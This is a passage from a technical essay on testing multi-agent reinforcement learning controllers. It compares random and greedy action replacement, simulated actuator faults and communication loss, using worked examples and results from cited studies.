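In a team, greedy replacement can also miss the worst outcome within a single step. Consider two drones that approach each other head-on, each with a policy of veering to its own right. The returns are:

| | Drone 2 veers right | Drone 2 veers left |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1 veers right** | 10 | 0 |
| **Drone 1 veers left** | 0 | 8 |

If one drone veers left, they collide. If both do, they pass safely with a slightly longer detour.

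Suppose the test replaces both drones' actions at the same step and picks each substitute separately, assuming the other drone follows its policy. For each drone, left looks worst, with a value of 0. Both veer left, and the return is 8. The worst joint action would have changed only one drone's command.

When each drone's action is replaced at rate ε, the expected return under the greedy test is 10(1 − ε)² + 8ε². At ε = 0.1, this is 8.18, against 8.10 for a test that chooses the two substitutes together, so the greedy test is almost as severe. At ε = 0.5, the returns are 4.5 and 2.5. Above a rate of about 0.56, replacing actions more often increases the expected return under the greedy test, and at ε = 1 it reaches 8, while purely random actions give 4.5.

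Low rates therefore avoid this problem when testing small teams but not large ones. With 38 inverters at ε = 0.1, two or more inverters have their actions replaced in about 90% of steps. Not all of these replacements interact, because an inverter mainly affects its neighbours.

The same difficulty arises when the environment changes instead of an action. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives an example in which the worst environment for one agent's value is not the worst for the team's. It therefore defines every agent's robust value by the worst case for the whole team. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) also searches jointly. To find the worst outcome for one agent, it treats all the agents as if a single controller directed them towards that outcome, using only actions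 that are optimal for each agent on its own.

A joint search grows quickly with the number of agents. With 17 settings per inverter, two inverters have 289 combinations, but six have about 24 million. The tester only needs to search over the agents perturbed at that step, so the search is often feasible for a small team. A method that needs less computation picks the substitutes one after another, taking the earlier ones into account and allowing the policy's own action as an option. In the drone example, this method would send the first drone left and leave the second on course. It can still miss damage that occurs only when two agents deviate together.

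### Critics and actions they have rarely seen

So far we have assumed exact Q-values, but a real critic is a neural network trained on the actions the team tried. Greedy replacement relies on its estimates for actions that a trained team avoids.

MADDPG learns from a buffer of past experience, and noise added to the policy's actions provides variety in that experience. The default noise scale in Li and colleagues' settings is 0.1. If that is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, an action differs from the policy's choice by more than 0.4 about once in 16,000 draws. Agents usually act at random during warm-up, which lasts 50,000 steps in these settings, but the buffer holds only 5,000 entries, so newer data would soon replace the warm-up data. If an inverter's policy chooses −0.6, the critic's estimate for +0.8 may therefore be largely extrapolation.

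Choosing the action with the lowest estimated value makes the critic's errors worse, because it favours actions whose value the critic underestimates. Suppose one of ten actions reduces the return by 5 units, the other nine have no effect on it, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 units. The harmful action then has the lowest estimate only about a third of the time. Random selection would pick it one time in ten, so the greedy choice is still better, but a tester who treated the result as the worst case would underestimate the damage by a factor of about three.

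This problem arose earlier in attacks on observations, where the attacker looks for a false measurement that leads the policy to the action with the lowest Q-value. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports that such attacks fail if the critic has learned poorly, and that they do not apply to PPO, which has no Q-function. The paper therefore trains a new Q-function for the finished policy, with an extra term that keeps its estimates stable under small changes. The resulting attack was sometimes much stronger than one using the original critic. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) likewise trains a new Q-function, using data that the policy under attack collects in the test environment.

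A newly trained Q-function would let a tester use the first greedy rule on MAPPO and HAPPO teams as well, and make their scores easier to compare with MADDPG's. Undisturbed episodes contain few of the actions that matter, but episodes from a random replacement test contain many, so a tester who has already run one has suitable training data. The update must assume that the policy chooses the next action, or the result will not be the ordinary Q-function.

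Results also vary by critic. For one critic-based attack, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained 30 value functions with different settings for each agent and reported the strongest attack among them. A greedy test with a single critic may be much weaker than the strongest test the method can produce.

In a simulator, the tester can check the critic's prediction directly by saving a state, executing the substitute action, letting the policy continue, and comparing the measured loss with the prediction. An even simpler check is to run the random test at the same rate and scope. If random replacement does more damage, the greedy score is not the worst case, but the tester cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the cause is the critic, the lack of foresight, or substitute actions that cancel each other out.

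### Training against the worst case

The theory was meant for training controllers as well as testing them. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots together with an adversary network, updating the agent ten times for each adversary update. They then tested the trained policies with random replacement and with altered body masses. In most tasks, the robust policies did better than ordinary ones, even without any disturbance. For replacement, a pole-balancing task was an exception. One explanation they offer is that too strong an adversary stops the agent from learning the task.

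Tessler and colleagues' experiments also departed from the theory. The optimal value is the same whichever side commits first, so training the adversary more intensively than the agent should lead to the same result. In practice it made performance worse, perhaps because the agent received fewer updates. The convergence proof assumes exact calculations, and they describe the neural-network version as a heuristic.

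*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) tests the same single-agent policies under random disturbances and against adversaries, so its results show whether robustness to the first carries over to the second. Its method, ROLAH, trains an agent against a group of adversaries and optimises its average return against the worst few, which is meant to keep the agent from becoming too cautious about one unlikely opponent. The paper compares ROLAH with training against no adversary, one adversary, and a population of adversaries sampled at random. In the hardest test, new adversaries are trained against each finished policy. The table gives normalised returns for a running robot (Half-Cheetah) and a walking one (Walker2d).

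| Training | Half-Cheetah, action noise | Half-Cheetah, trained adversary | Walker2d, action noise | Walker2d, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| One adversary | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Random choice from a population | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ROLAH | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On Half-Cheetah, training with one adversary ties with ROLAH under noise but keeps much less of its return against a trained adversary. On Walker2d, the population method scores less than half as well as ordinary training under noise, but almost the same against an adversary. The spreads are wide, up to ±0.37 on Walker2d, so small differences mean little. The adversaries also pushed on the robot's body instead of replacing its commands, so the two tests differ in more than whether the disturbance is random or hostile.

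Training usually has to assume an attack rate, which may be wrong. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) trained agents for an attack probability of 0.1 and tested them at other rates. The agents still did better than the standard algorithms in most cases. On a cliff-walking task, they performed about as well as Sarsa, but their results were more stable.

Liu and colleagues studied how much data is needed to prepare a policy for worst-case action replacements. Their algorithm replaces actions during training and keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each value. The gap between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy is from the best one. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm comes within a small error δ of the best robust value after a number of episodes proportional to SAH³/δ², apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary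 reinforcement learning has the same lower bound on episodes, so preparing for worst-case replacements need not take substantially more data. The result applies to problems small enough to list every state and action, which excludes most teams of robots or inverters.

For neural networks, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training an adversary at all. They add a second critic whose target assumes the worst disturbance at every later step:

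$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

The agent then learns from a weighted combination of the ordinary critic and this one. When the two critics push the policy in opposing directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each update. Nie and colleagues report that the method improves robustness against several kinds of action adversary and maintains performance when there is no disturbance.

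Their ϵ limits the size of a disturbance δ added to every action, so it is not a replacement rate. For replacement, the term in brackets would become (1 − ε)Q(s′, a′) + ε min Q(s′, b), with a′ drawn from the policy and the minimum taken over all substitutes b. A tester could train such a critic for a finished policy and pick the action with the lowest value. In the two-step example, the values would be −20.5 for b and −1.2 for a, so the tester would find the route through T. But every update would take a minimum over uncertain estimates, which can carry the critic's errors about rare actions from one state to the next.

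## Actuator failure: what random actions imitate and what they miss

Random replacement is often used to simulate a broken actuator. An actuator is a part, such as a motor, a valve or an inverter's power electronics, that turns a command into a physical effect. Real actuators fail in several ways, most of which look quite different from a random action.

### How actuators fail

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of engineering that keeps a machine working after a part of it fails. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021), a survey of such methods for vehicles, describes actuator faults with one general equation. In the notation used here, it is

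$$a_{\text{executed}}(t)=k(t)\,a(t)+b(t)$$

where a is the intended command, k is the actuator's effectiveness (between 0 and 1) and b is an error added to the result. A healthy actuator has k = 1 and b = 0. The table gives the common faults for commands between −1 and 1, with the perturbation that would reproduce each one in a simulator.

| Fault | k and b | Example | Matching perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
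| Stuck at a value | k = 0, b constant | A rudder jams at an angle | Replace every action with the same value |
| Limp | k = 0, b = 0 | A motor loses power and its joint swings freely | Replace every force command with zero |
| Driven to its limit | k = 0, b = 1 or −1 | A short circuit opens a valve fully | Replace every action with the same extreme value |
| Partial loss of effectiveness | k between 0 and 1, b = 0 | A worn motor delivers 75% of the torque | Blend every action with zero |
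| Constant offset | k = 1, b constant | A badly calibrated arm always reaches 5 mm too far to the left | Add the same number to every action |
| Intermittent fault | k and b switch between healthy and faulty values | A loose connector cuts out when the machine vibrates | Replace actions in runs of random length |

Random replacement sets k to 0 and draws b at random for a single step, after which the actuator works normally again. The nearest real fault is therefore an intermittent one with very short interruptions. According to the survey, researchers in fault-tolerant control rarely study faults that vary over time, so the random test mostly covers failures they have neglected and leaves out the ones they understand best.

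Several faults can occur together. In *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), a simulated spacecraft actuator's effectiveness starts to fall smoothly towards 75% after 5 seconds, and the actuator acquires an offset of 10% of the nominal command after 15 seconds. An offset can also reduce an actuator's range. If b is +0.3 and the hardware cannot go beyond 1, every command above 0.7 has the same effect, and the actuator's output can no longer go below −0.7.

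A tester can simulate a limp actuator by replacing the action with zero if the action is a force. If the action is a target position, zero commands the joint to hold its central position, which takes a working motor, so the tester has to switch off the motor inside the simulator instead. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two faults that make the valves of a heavy wheeled robot stop responding to the controller: a stuck valve receives a fixed non-zero signal, while a valve with no control signal receives zero.

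With a bell-shaped policy, greedy replacement most closely resembles an actuator driven to its limit. But the limit can change from one step to the next, while a short-circuited valve stays open.

Real faults also tend to affect one actuator at a time. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) gives each actuator of each agent its own effectiveness, so one of an agent's motors can fail while the others keep working. Random replacement changes all components of an agent's action at once. In a robot hand, every joint the agent controls would move randomly for one step, whereas a real fault might stiffen only one finger.

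### A loss of effectiveness, on average

Averaged over many steps, random replacement does resemble one of the faults in the table. Suppose the intended command is a, and the tester replaces it at rate ε with a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The uniform draw has mean 0 and mean square 1/3, so

$$\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{executed}}]=(1-\varepsilon)\,a$$

$$\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{executed}}^2]=(1-\varepsilon)\,a^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

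Subtracting the square of the mean from the mean square gives the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}[a_{\text{executed}}]=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,a^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

On average, random replacement delivers what an actuator with effectiveness 1 − ε would. At ε = 0.2, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.4 on average, as if the actuator had lost 20% of its strength. An actuator with that fault would deliver 0.4 every time, but the randomly replaced command has a standard deviation of 0.33, more than three times the change in the mean.

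The resemblance also depends on the action range being centred on zero. For a valve whose opening runs from 0 to 1, the mean opening is (1 − ε)a + ε/2. At ε = 0.2, a valve that should be closed is 10% open on average, so the test adds an offset to the loss of effectiveness. The comparison does not apply to discrete actions such as traffic-signal phases.

To test for partial loss of effectiveness, it is easier and more accurate to multiply the commands by 0.8.

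### How long a failure lasts

The mean and variance describe only a single step, so they don't measure duration. Because the tester draws each replacement independently, a run of hits continues with probability ε at every step and lasts 1/(1 − ε) steps on average, or 1.25 steps at ε = 0.2. The probability that ten hits in a row begin at a given step is 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million. In the one-agent test on the voltage network, with 200 steps per episode, such a run would occur in about one episode in 64,000. Even then, the agent would execute ten different random commands, and the chance that the last nine all lie within 0.1 of the first is roughly one in a billion.

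A jammed motor, by contrast, stays jammed until someone repairs it. The difference matters because many machines respond slowly to commands. As a simple example, take a machine whose response x moves a tenth of the way towards the executed command at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+0.1\,a_{\text{executed},t}$$

Suppose the command is always 0.5 and the response has settled there. If a random action replaces the command with −0.7 for one step, the response drops to 0.38, then recovers to 0.46 after ten normal steps. If the actuator sticks at −0.7 instead, the response falls to −0.28 after ten steps and eventually settles at −0.7. Inertia limits the effect of a brief error by averaging it with the correct commands before and after, but a stuck actuator stops applying those commands.

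The duration of the faults can be changed on its own. In this version, a healthy actuator fails with probability 0.005 per step and sticks at a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.02 per step. In the long run, the actuator is still faulty in 20% of steps and the executed commands have the same mean and variance as before, but each fault now lasts 50 steps on average.

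| Faulty in 20% of steps, command 0.5 | Standard deviation of executed commands | Standard deviation of response |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hits, 1.25 steps on average | 0.33 | 0.075 |
| Stuck faults, 50 steps on average | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The slow response removes most of the disturbance from independent hits and almost none of it from the longer faults. (The calculation leaves out the policy, which would normally react to the error and change its command.)

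Inertia protects some systems more than others. An inverter reaches its new setting long before the next three-minute control step, so even a single perturbed action has its full effect on the voltage for that step. At a junction, one step of the wrong phase makes a few cars wait a little longer, but if the signal stays green for an empty side road, the queue on the main road keeps growing and may block the next junction.

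A long fault at least gives the controller time to identify it. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy receives six numbers that specify whether the two ailerons and the rudder are each stuck, and at what deflection. The paper assumes that these numbers are available in flight, for example from a module that compares commanded and measured positions. The guarantees in the 2015 work on multi-agent fault recovery likewise depend on having the correct location and type of the fault.

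Random replacement gives a controller that diagnoses faults and adapts to them almost no chance to use its diagnosis. At ε = 0.2, an agent whose action was replaced acts normally at the next step 80% of the time. So the random test can be too lenient because its faults are short, and too harsh on controllers that adapt because its faults are unpredictable.

### The 2020 experiments on faults during training

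Two studies from 2020 varied actuation faults across several robots or learners. Both introduced the faults during training, and their agents learned the same task in parallel without working as a team.

In *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues trained one shared policy on data from 30 simulated robot arms, each reaching for an object. They disturbed either the measurements or the movements of 5, 15 or 25 of the arms. A fixed actuation error shifted the gripper by 5 mm along one axis, while a variable error was redrawn at each step from between 5 and 10 mm.

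Actuation errors did more harm than measurement errors, and variable errors made learning less stable than fixed ones. The policy learned the task even when half of the arms had a small fixed error, but performance dropped sharply as the difference between the two halves grew. Fixed errors may have done less harm because a policy can learn to work with a constant offset. However, the variable errors were also larger, averaging 7.5 mm, so the comparison is not quite fair.

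The experiment addresses a different question from the argument about duration, although its result seems to contradict that argument. When a fixed fault is present throughout training, the policy learns to do the task with that fault, whereas a motor that jams after training puts the policy in a situation it may never have seen.

The same researchers then studied wrong actions in two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (2020). Sixteen learners each played their own copy of a game and pooled their experience to train one policy. Faulty learners sometimes executed the opposite of the chosen action. In Pong, a single learner that was always wrong stopped the policy from improving. Learning also failed when that learner was wrong in 20% of its steps, but was only slightly unstable at 10% and nearly normal at 5%. In Breakout, 10%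 prevented learning, while 2.5% gave acceptable results.

These thresholds are surprisingly low, since 20% of one learner's actions is only 1.25% of all actions. The paper concludes that the total share of wrong actions matters more than how they are distributed over learners and time. That conclusion does not carry over to a running team. In the Atari experiments, a wrong action spoiled some of the shared training data but never interfered with another player. In a team, the other agents have to cope with the consequences, and it matters whether one agent fails permanently or several fail briefly.

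### Disabling an agent for the whole episode

A more recent experiment allows a comparison of the two kinds of test on the same teams. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained teams on the StarCraft benchmark from which SMAX derives. Most of their teams use QMIX, an algorithm that combines each agent's Q-function into an estimate for the whole team.

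Their random test disturbs observations as well as actions. At each step, one agent receives slightly noisy observations, and with probability 0.3, a randomly chosen agent takes a random valid action. In the disabled-agent test, which is the team equivalent of a limp actuator, one randomly chosen unit stands still throughout the battle and contributes nothing.

The table compares four ways of training QMIX: without disturbances, with random actions, against coordinated attacks on actions (WALL), and with the paper's method, IBAL, which hides teammates from one another and disrupts their actions. Each cell gives the win rate in the random test, then the win rate with one agent disabled, both averaged over five training seeds.

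| Team | No disturbances | Random actions | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 45.0% / 0.0% | 42.3% / 0.0% | 48.3% / 0.0% | 62.3% / 25.0% |
| 3 stalkers | 61.2% / 5.2% | 76.0% / 12.5% | 90.0% / 37.5% | 89.0% / 93.5% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 75.0% / 0.0% | 79.0% / 2.1% | 91.7% / 7.3% | 93.3% / 81.7% |
| 8 marines | 83.0% / 13.3% | 84.0% / 22.3% | 92.2% / 25.4% | 94.5% / 87.0% |
| 9 mixed units | 84.7% / 80.8% | 90.0% / 80.6% | 96.3% / 80.2% | 97.3% / 99.0% |
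| 10 mixed units | 81.3% / 51.0% | 93.7% / 81.2% | 93.0% / 77.1% | 98.3% / 92.7% |

For the team of two stalkers and three zealots, WALL and IBAL are 1.6 percentage points apart in the random test and 74.4 points apart when one agent is disabled. Someone who ran only the random test would have judged the two methods about equal.

Disabling an agent can be expected to lower win rates. The test changes one agent's action at every step, compared with an average of 0.3 random actions per step across the team, and a team of three marines loses a third of its firepower when one stops fighting. With eight marines, IBAL still wins 87.0% of battles with seven working units, while the team trained without disturbances wins only 13.3%. Most of that team's losses must therefore come from an inability to adapt rather than from lost firepower.

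Training with random actions gave little protection against a disabled agent. It raised the win rate by 30 points for the team of ten, but by at most 9 points for any other team. With two disabled agents, it raised the win rate from 1.0% to 10.4% for the team of ten and lowered it from 35.4% to 26.3% for the team of nine. IBAL won 58.1% of these battles with the team of ten and 71.0% with the team of nine. No method could cope with two disabled agents in the four smaller teams.

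Lee, Kang and colleagues attribute IBAL's success to training in which different groups of agents lose contact with one another. How long each disruption lasts may also matter. IBAL keeps the same groups for a whole episode, while training with random actions picks a new agent for each perturbation. The paper's experiments don't separate these two explanations.

The recorded battles show some ways teams adapt to a disabled unit. When one of eight marines is disabled, weakened units fall back while a healthier one holds the front, and the survivors later concentrate their fire on a single enemy. When the healer in the team of ten is disabled, the other units protect their weakened teammates and sometimes attack the enemy's healer.

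A disabled unit is a fairly mild failure because it does not work against its teammates. An inverter stuck at full injection forces its neighbours to absorb the reactive power it keeps producing. The results therefore show how a team copes with losing a member, but not with a member that keeps taking harmful actions.

### Choosing a test

Random replacement imitates faults fairly well when they last about one control step and have unpredictable effects, such as a loose contact or a processor that occasionally produces a garbage value. The number of steps a fault lasts depends on how often the controller sends commands, as well as on the hardware. A half-second dropout is a small part of one step for an inverter that receives a command every three minutes, but it lasts 25 steps for a robot that receives 50 commands per second.

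Faults that last longer need their own test, even when a team scores well in the random test. A team that scores poorly in the random test won't necessarily fail with a permanent fault. For example, IBAL's teams of three stalkers and nine mixed units won slightly more often with a disabled agent than under random disturbances.

None of the 13 disturbances that Li and colleagues tested holds an agent's action at a fixed value. They chose the traffic and voltage environments partly to study control when some cooperating agents are unavailable, but even their one-agent random test leaves most of the affected agent's actions unchanged. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how the controllers would perform if a traffic signal or an inverter failed permanently.

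Permanent faults are also easier to test thoroughly than random ones, because there are fewer combinations. Six inverters and nine stuck values from −0.8 to 0.8 give 54 single faults. A tester can run all of them on the same set of days and report which inverter and which value do the most damage. Testing every pair of stuck inverters adds 1,215 cases, which is still practical in a simulator. For faults that end by themselves or after a repair, the tester can use the failure and recovery probabilities described above and set the average duration from maintenance records.

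## Communication loss: dropped commands, dropped messages and random actions

Li and colleagues also use random replacement to represent communication failure. They write that agents may default to random actions when communication fails, but give no example of a system that does so.

Whether the claim holds depends on what the link carries. Some links, such as the radio link between a ground station and a drone, carry commands from the computer that runs a policy to the machine that executes them. The machine needs a default action for when a command is lost. Other links carry messages between agents, such as a drone's position or the length of the queue at a junction. An agent that misses a message still chooses its own action, but with less information.

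If drones or inverters run their policies on board, the team can lose messages but has no long-distance command link to lose. If one central computer runs all the policies, the system can lose both incoming measurements and outgoing commands.

### When a command does not arrive

An actuator that receives no command usually applies zero or holds its last command. Imer, Yüksel and Başar (2006), in *Optimal Control of Dynamical Systems over Unreliable Communication Links*, justify applying zero because it uses the least control energy. Digital controllers already hold the last command between updates. More complex machines often have a safe mode, a programmed response such as landing.

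Suppose a utility runs the inverter policies in its control room. Around noon, inverter 4 receives −0.6, and the next command, −0.58, is lost. Holding the old command gives an error of 0.02, applying zero gives 0.58, and applying a random command gives 0.61 on average. If the link stays down until evening, when the policy would choose +0.4, the errors are 1.0 for the held command, 0.4 for zero and 0.5 on average for a random command. Holding therefore gives the smallest error of the three when the gap is short, but the largest when it is long.

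This comparison ignores feedback: a wrong command changes the state of the machine, which changes the commands that follow. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, includes this feedback for linear systems that lose each command independently with a fixed probability. In one of his examples, the distance x from a target grows by 20% per step unless the command u corrects it:

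$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t$$

With a perfect link, the command u = −1.2x brings x to zero in one step. Now suppose half the commands are lost. Schenato measures the expected sum of squared errors, starting from x = 1. If the actuator applies zero when a command is lost, the same rule is still the best, and the total is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 1.2²), or about 3.6. If it repeats the last command it received, the best rule is much more cautious, u = −0.375x, because the actuator may apply the same correction several times in a row. The total is then 8.2.

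Schenato does not consider random commands, but they are easy to add. Suppose the actuator replaces each lost command with a number drawn uniformly from −1.2 to 1.2. The best rule is again u = −1.2x, and the expected squared error follows

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2]=0.5\,\big(1.44\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]+0.48\big)$$

| Response to a lost command | Squared error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Total over all steps |
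|---|---|---|---|
| Apply zero | 0.19 | 0.04 | 3.6 |
| Hold the last command | 0.51 | 0.20 | 8.2 |
| Apply a random command | 0.88 | 0.86 | Grows without limit |

The error eventually disappears if each dropped command is replaced with zero or the previous command, but with random replacements it settles at 0.86, almost as large as at the start. The random commands average zero, so all of the extra error relative to using zero comes from noise.

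The table pairs each fallback with the control rule that suits it best, but a policy trained with a perfect link is not tuned to any fallback. If the controller keeps using u = −1.2x and the actuator holds the last command after a loss, the expected squared error grows without limit once the loss rate exceeds about 25%. A command that arrives brings x to zero, but if the next one is lost, the actuator repeats the old command and pushes x past the target. With zero as the fallback, the same controller tolerates loss rates of up to 69%. A learned policy that makes large, fast corrections could fail in the same way under hold, and a random-action test might not reveal it.

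Hold has the advantage when abrupt commands are costly. Schenato's full measure adds a penalty for the square of each command. If that penalty has ten times the weight of the squared error, his equations give the following totals, again with the best rule for each fallback:

| Commands lost | Apply zero | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 65% | 86 | 148 |

Hold gives a smoother series of commands, which helps until long gaps become common. Schenato concludes that neither fallback is always better, even in systems this simple. He also mentions a more elaborate option in which each packet contains several future commands for the actuator to work through if later packets are lost.

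### A quadrotor that loses its radio link

The Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, combines several of these responses. A computer on the ground can send it a stream of setpoints, which are targets for its position, speed or tilt. If the stream stops, the drone sets its tilt angles to zero after a short timeout to stay stable, then turns off its motors and falls after a longer one, according to *commanders setpoints*, a documentation page from the manufacturer, Bitcraze. Before the first timeout, it presumably follows the last setpoint, because each setpoint is valid until the next one arrives, according to an older Bitcraze page, *Commander*.

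The length of the timeouts matters. In *Uncontrolable when battery is almost empty*, a thread on the manufacturer's forum, a user describes a drone that lost its radio link when the battery was low and flew away. Its shutdown timeout was 2,000 milliseconds. Another participant suggested about 600, and the user reported that a shorter timeout stopped the drone from flying away.

The response also depends on which software is in control. When the drone plans its flight path on board, a lack of new setpoints does not shut down the motors. Bitcraze's *The supervisor* describes an optional watchdog that stops the motors if no "keepalive" signal arrives for one second. The drone then stays locked until someone restarts it. The software could in principle make a controlled landing instead, but Bitcraze has not implemented this.

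None of these responses involves random actions. To test how a swarm copes with a lost radio link, a tester would have to reproduce the sequence of responses and its timeouts. Once the motors stop, the team has permanently lost a member, as in the disabled-agent test on StarCraft teams.

### When a message does not arrive

An agent that misses a message has a gap in its observation history hᵢ, but its policy πᵢ still chooses the action. A dropped message is therefore closer to an observation perturbation than to an action perturbation. The agent's software may fill the gap with zeros, the last message received or a prediction.

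There is still an argument for random replacement here, since a neural network that has never seen a missing message may respond to one with an almost arbitrary action. But a deterministic policy responds to the same gap in the same way every time, so its errors can all push in one direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out. And if the policy barely uses the message, losing it hardly changes the action.

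The importance of a message can also depend on what else the agent knows. *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents traffic-signal controllers for junctions where sensors fail or do not cover every lane. Each junction supplements its own measurements with information from its neighbours. Losing a neighbour's message would probably do most harm at a junction whose own sensors are not working.

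One fault can also affect several agents at once. If four drones all exchange messages and one drone's transmitter fails, the other three stop receiving its position at the same moment, although their own equipment works. If the transmitter is down in 10% of steps, all three lack the position in those steps. A random test with ε = 0.1 perturbs each drone independently, so it perturbs all three together in only one step in 1,000.

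### Independent and bursty loss

The simplest tests drop each message independently with a fixed probability. Real radio links often lose many messages in a row, for example while a building blocks the signal. Engineers commonly describe these bursts with the Gilbert–Elliott model. In this model, the link switches between a good state and a bad one, and loses a larger share of messages in the bad state (*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, 2025). Independent loss is the special case in which both states lose the same share.

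The age of an agent's information depends on how message losses are grouped as well as on the average loss rate. Suppose a drone flies at 2 metres per second, reports its position ten times per second, and has 20% of its messages lost. If losses are independent, a gap lasts 1.25 messages on average, and the last reported position is on average 0.25 metres behind the true one during a gap. If the same share of messages is lost in bursts of ten on average, that distance is 2 metres. An error of 0.25 metres may fit within the safety distance between two drones, but an error of 2 metres could cause a collision.

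The method in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) keeps 85% of its normal performance when 20% of packets are lost, and 78% under a Gilbert–Elliott model, where losses come in bursts, with a 10% burst probability. This suggests that bursts do more harm, although the two tests may not have lost the same share of messages, because a burst probability is not an average loss rate.

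### Experiments with lost messages

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) gives the clearest case of agents acting randomly without communication. In its navigation task, a coordinator sends each of four agents a series of three waypoints on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents have no other way to learn their targets, and without messages they walk at random. They reach 96.7% of the waypoints when every message arrives, 10.0% when 80% of messages are lost, and 3.6% with no messages.

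The experimenters designed the agents to walk at random. In the same task, agents whose information was up to 20 steps out of date reached only 2.5% of the waypoints. The difference from random walking is about four waypoints out of 360 over 30 episodes, so it may be due to chance, but acting on old instructions was clearly no better than walking at random.

The waypoint changes only when an agent reaches it, so an agent that stores its last instruction should perform almost as well when the next few messages are lost. Bansal and Gangwani's own method sends every message twice and, by their description, reuses the last state received if both copies are lost. Yet it reaches only 21.9% of waypoints at 80% loss. Agents that were still using their last instruction would probably reach more, so most of the drop in performance may come from how the simulation handles missing messages.

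Packet loss had no effect on a second task, in which the agents combine their detections of objects, because agents that never communicated scored just as well. Outdated messages were worse than no messages, reducing the score from 95.8 to 14.0 by adding objects that were not there.

Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, study how the replacement for a missing message affects performance. They train MAPPO teams with perfect communication and use a second network to predict missing observations. The standard predictor learns equally from all the team's experience, while the "value-aware" one gives more weight to steps that went better than the critic predicted. Each cell below gives the average return with the standard predictor, then with the value-aware one.

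| Task | All messages arrive | 20% arrive | None arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −24.4 / −24.3 | −35.9 / −26.3 | −102.6 / −37.5 |
| SimpleSpreadXY, 2 agents | −153.8 / −153.8 | −171.4 / −163.5 | −213.8 / −188.9 |
| SimpleSpreadXY, 4 agents | −834.4 / −834.4 | −981.7 / −937.0 | −1264.4 / −1133.6 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −423.4 / −423.4 | −421.5 / −423.5 | −422.0 / −424.6 |
| SpeakerListener | −27.2 / −27.2 | −26.6 / −29.0 | −27.0 / −27.4 |

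In HearSee, one agent sees the target but not its own position, and the other sees the agents' positions but not the target. When no messages arrive, the return is about four times as negative as with full communication if the controller uses the standard predictor, but only about one and a half times as negative if it uses the value-aware predictor. The damage from the same communication loss can therefore vary widely with how the controller makes up for the missing messages. A random-action test bypasses the predictor.

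In SpeakerListener, losing every message makes no difference, which is odd because the listener has to reach a goal that only the speaker can see. Perhaps the trained team made little use of the messages even when they arrived. Kafadar and colleagues tested only independent losses and left time-correlated losses to later work.

Other experiments also find very different tolerances:

- In *MUTE* (2026), the win rates of competing methods fall sharply in several tasks once more than 20–30% of messages are dropped. The paper's own method still wins about 90% of battles in one StarCraft task when nearly 80% are dropped. The paper attributes this to keeping the messages that matter. If the method itself chose which messages to drop, the result shows how few the team needs, and a faulty radio would make no such choice.
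- *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests teams of four robots with 50%, 75% and 95% of messages dropped, in 50 runs each. Success declines gradually. In the example shown for 95%, only one robot completes its task. The policies never experienced message loss in training, and the paper credits their tolerance to continual replanning over a short horizon.
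- *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) blocks communication between pairs of agents for several steps in a row. Its algorithm still learns well when up to 60% of the connections are down. This is evidence about learning with poor links, and a finished team might react differently to a link that starts to fail after training.

The rate of message loss a team should tolerate depends on the task, because some tasks require more communication than others. Comparing a team's return with all messages and with none gives a rough measure of how much the team needs to communicate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes earlier methods for reducing that need or coping with missing messages, such as dropping messages at random during training, storing old messages in a buffer, or letting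 agents learn how long to wait for late ones.

### Messages altered on purpose

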